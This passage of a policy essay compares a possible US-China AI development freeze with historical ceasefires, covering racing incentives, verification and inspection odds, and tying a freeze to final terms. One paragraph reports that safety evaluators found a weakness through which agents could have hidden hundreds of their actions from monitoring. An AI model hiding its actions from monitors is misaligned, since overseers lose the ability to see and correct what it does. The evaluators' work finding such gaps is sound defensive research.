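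As in Powell's model, a shift in strength doesn't have to prevent a treaty if the alternative is destructive enough. The New Indian Express describes a similar result in a study of AI races from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the trailing developer sprints to overtake it. Sprinting stops being attractive when the trailing developer worries more about catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. The study also finds that agreement becomes harder as the prize for winning grows. Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI wins", seems to think the prize is about as large as it could be.

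Of the four mechanisms, this one transfers best, because it requires only that one side can improve its position during the halt and then demand more. It doesn't depend on casualties or anything else peculiar to war. The problem may be worse for AI than for territory, since the balance between AI developers could change in months, whereas Azerbaijan needed over two decades to overtake Armenia. But Armenia could track Azerbaijan's build-up by counting budgets and tanks. With AI, the two sides may not know who is gaining, and neither Karabakh nor Powell's basic model is much of a guide to that situation.

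### What monitoring would have to do

Monitored ceasefires in civil wars last longer than those that rest only on promises, though monitoring may explain only part of the difference. The company pauses of 2026 resemble the ceasefires that rest only on promises. A freeze would need something stronger, but a training run is harder to detect from across a border than fighting is, and one breach might matter far more than one ceasefire violation.

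Peacekeepers can contain a ceasefire violation after it happens. But if leaders think a single secret AI project could decide the race, inspectors have to find it before it succeeds. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting such a project each month. If the project needs a year to gain a decisive lead, they have a 72% chance of catching it in time. If AI systems speed up the research so that it needs only three months, the chance falls to 27%. Monitoring good enough for a ceasefire could therefore be inadequate for an AI freeze, and it would become less effective as AI improved.

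A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes, according to The New Indian Express. This is why Amodei wants evaluators inside companies, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this, but Zvi reports that they aren't giving the evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

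Even with limited access, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If an American company hesitates to show everything to friendly evaluators, the United States and China seem unlikely to show each other more any time soon. Jeremie Harris says the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't yet exist.

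One response is to start with what each side can already check, as governments did in the 1963 test ban, and accept the risk that work moves to whatever the agreement leaves out. Governments can also set up some of what a freeze would need before it begins. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. These steps would help with accidents even if no freeze followed. They would also give officials from both sides practice in dealing with each other, as UN observers did for the two armies in El Salvador before their ceasefire.

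Werner and Yuen's warning about imposed ceasefires is less relevant here, because no outside power could impose a freeze on the United States and China. Those two countries could impose one on everyone else, but it would probably last only as long as they kept enforcing it. If one of them cheated, the main penalty would be that the other started racing again, which is a weak deterrent to a country that has already gained a lead in secret.

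### Tying a freeze to final terms

Ceasefires tied to a political settlement last longest, but mostly because the parties have already settled. Their durability is therefore a poor reason to demand complete AI rules before a freeze. If the two governments could agree on those rules now, they would have little need for a freeze as a first step.

The Iranian interim deal is a more useful precedent because it set a deadline, outlined a final agreement and kept sanctions in place. An AI equivalent would be a short freeze with a written list of what the parties still had to settle: how to verify compliance, what evidence of safety would let development resume, and who would judge that evidence. If companies could resume once they met those conditions, their lost revenue would also give them a reason to push for a treaty, as in the third row of the table on costs.

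A serious disadvantage of an expiry date is that developers would know when the race might restart, so they could stockpile chips and prepare training runs for that day, as the Soviet Union secretly prepared its 1961 tests. Negotiators would have to limit those preparations too, or accept the risk of a sudden jump in capability when the freeze expired. A freeze that renews automatically unless a party objects would make such a jump less predictable, but would also make it easier to leave the final terms unsettled.

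Amodei's plan for dealing with China takes smaller steps. According to The New Indian Express, it has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Starting with something both sides want is sensible, and the agreement on military decisions suggests that they can agree on such a step. But the plan leaves the hardest step until last, as the Agreed Framework with North Korea did. Governments could stop after the first level and tell voters they had dealt with the problem. El Salvador's peace process suggests a partial remedy, which is to make each side's next step depend on the other completing its previous one.

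It is debatable how much we can infer from this evidence about an AI freeze. Iran is a single case, and its government already wanted a deal. Trump and Xi have not shown that they want a freeze, let alone a treaty to follow it.

### Whether a lasting freeze without a treaty would be a failure

Korea has no peace treaty, but the armistice has still spared its people another war. A year of ceasefire saves the people who would have died that year, but a year's freeze on AI may only move the danger to a later year, so a freeze that lasts is not necessarily a success.

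The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to The Korea Times. A ten-year freeze would leave that risk unchanged if companies learned nothing and then built the same systems in the same way. But if they used the time to halve the risk, the freeze would have been very valuable even if it never led to a treaty. Amodei thinks that one or two extra years spent on making AI systems do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the risk. He has an interest in believing that his company's research works, but he is also arguing for a slower pace than his investors might like.

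A long freeze would also do harm that a ceasefire doesn't. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a freeze lasting decades would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented, though existing models could still help medical researchers. Antarctica is therefore the wrong comparison, because no cure depended on settling the territorial claims there.

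The informal halt in nuclear testing is a better comparison. It has lasted for decades without a treaty in force, and the countries that stopped testing found the weapons they already had acceptable. An AI freeze might last in the same way if governments became satisfied with existing systems and could verify that their rivals had stopped. If chip stockpiles kept growing and algorithms kept improving, the freeze would be more like the ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabakh.
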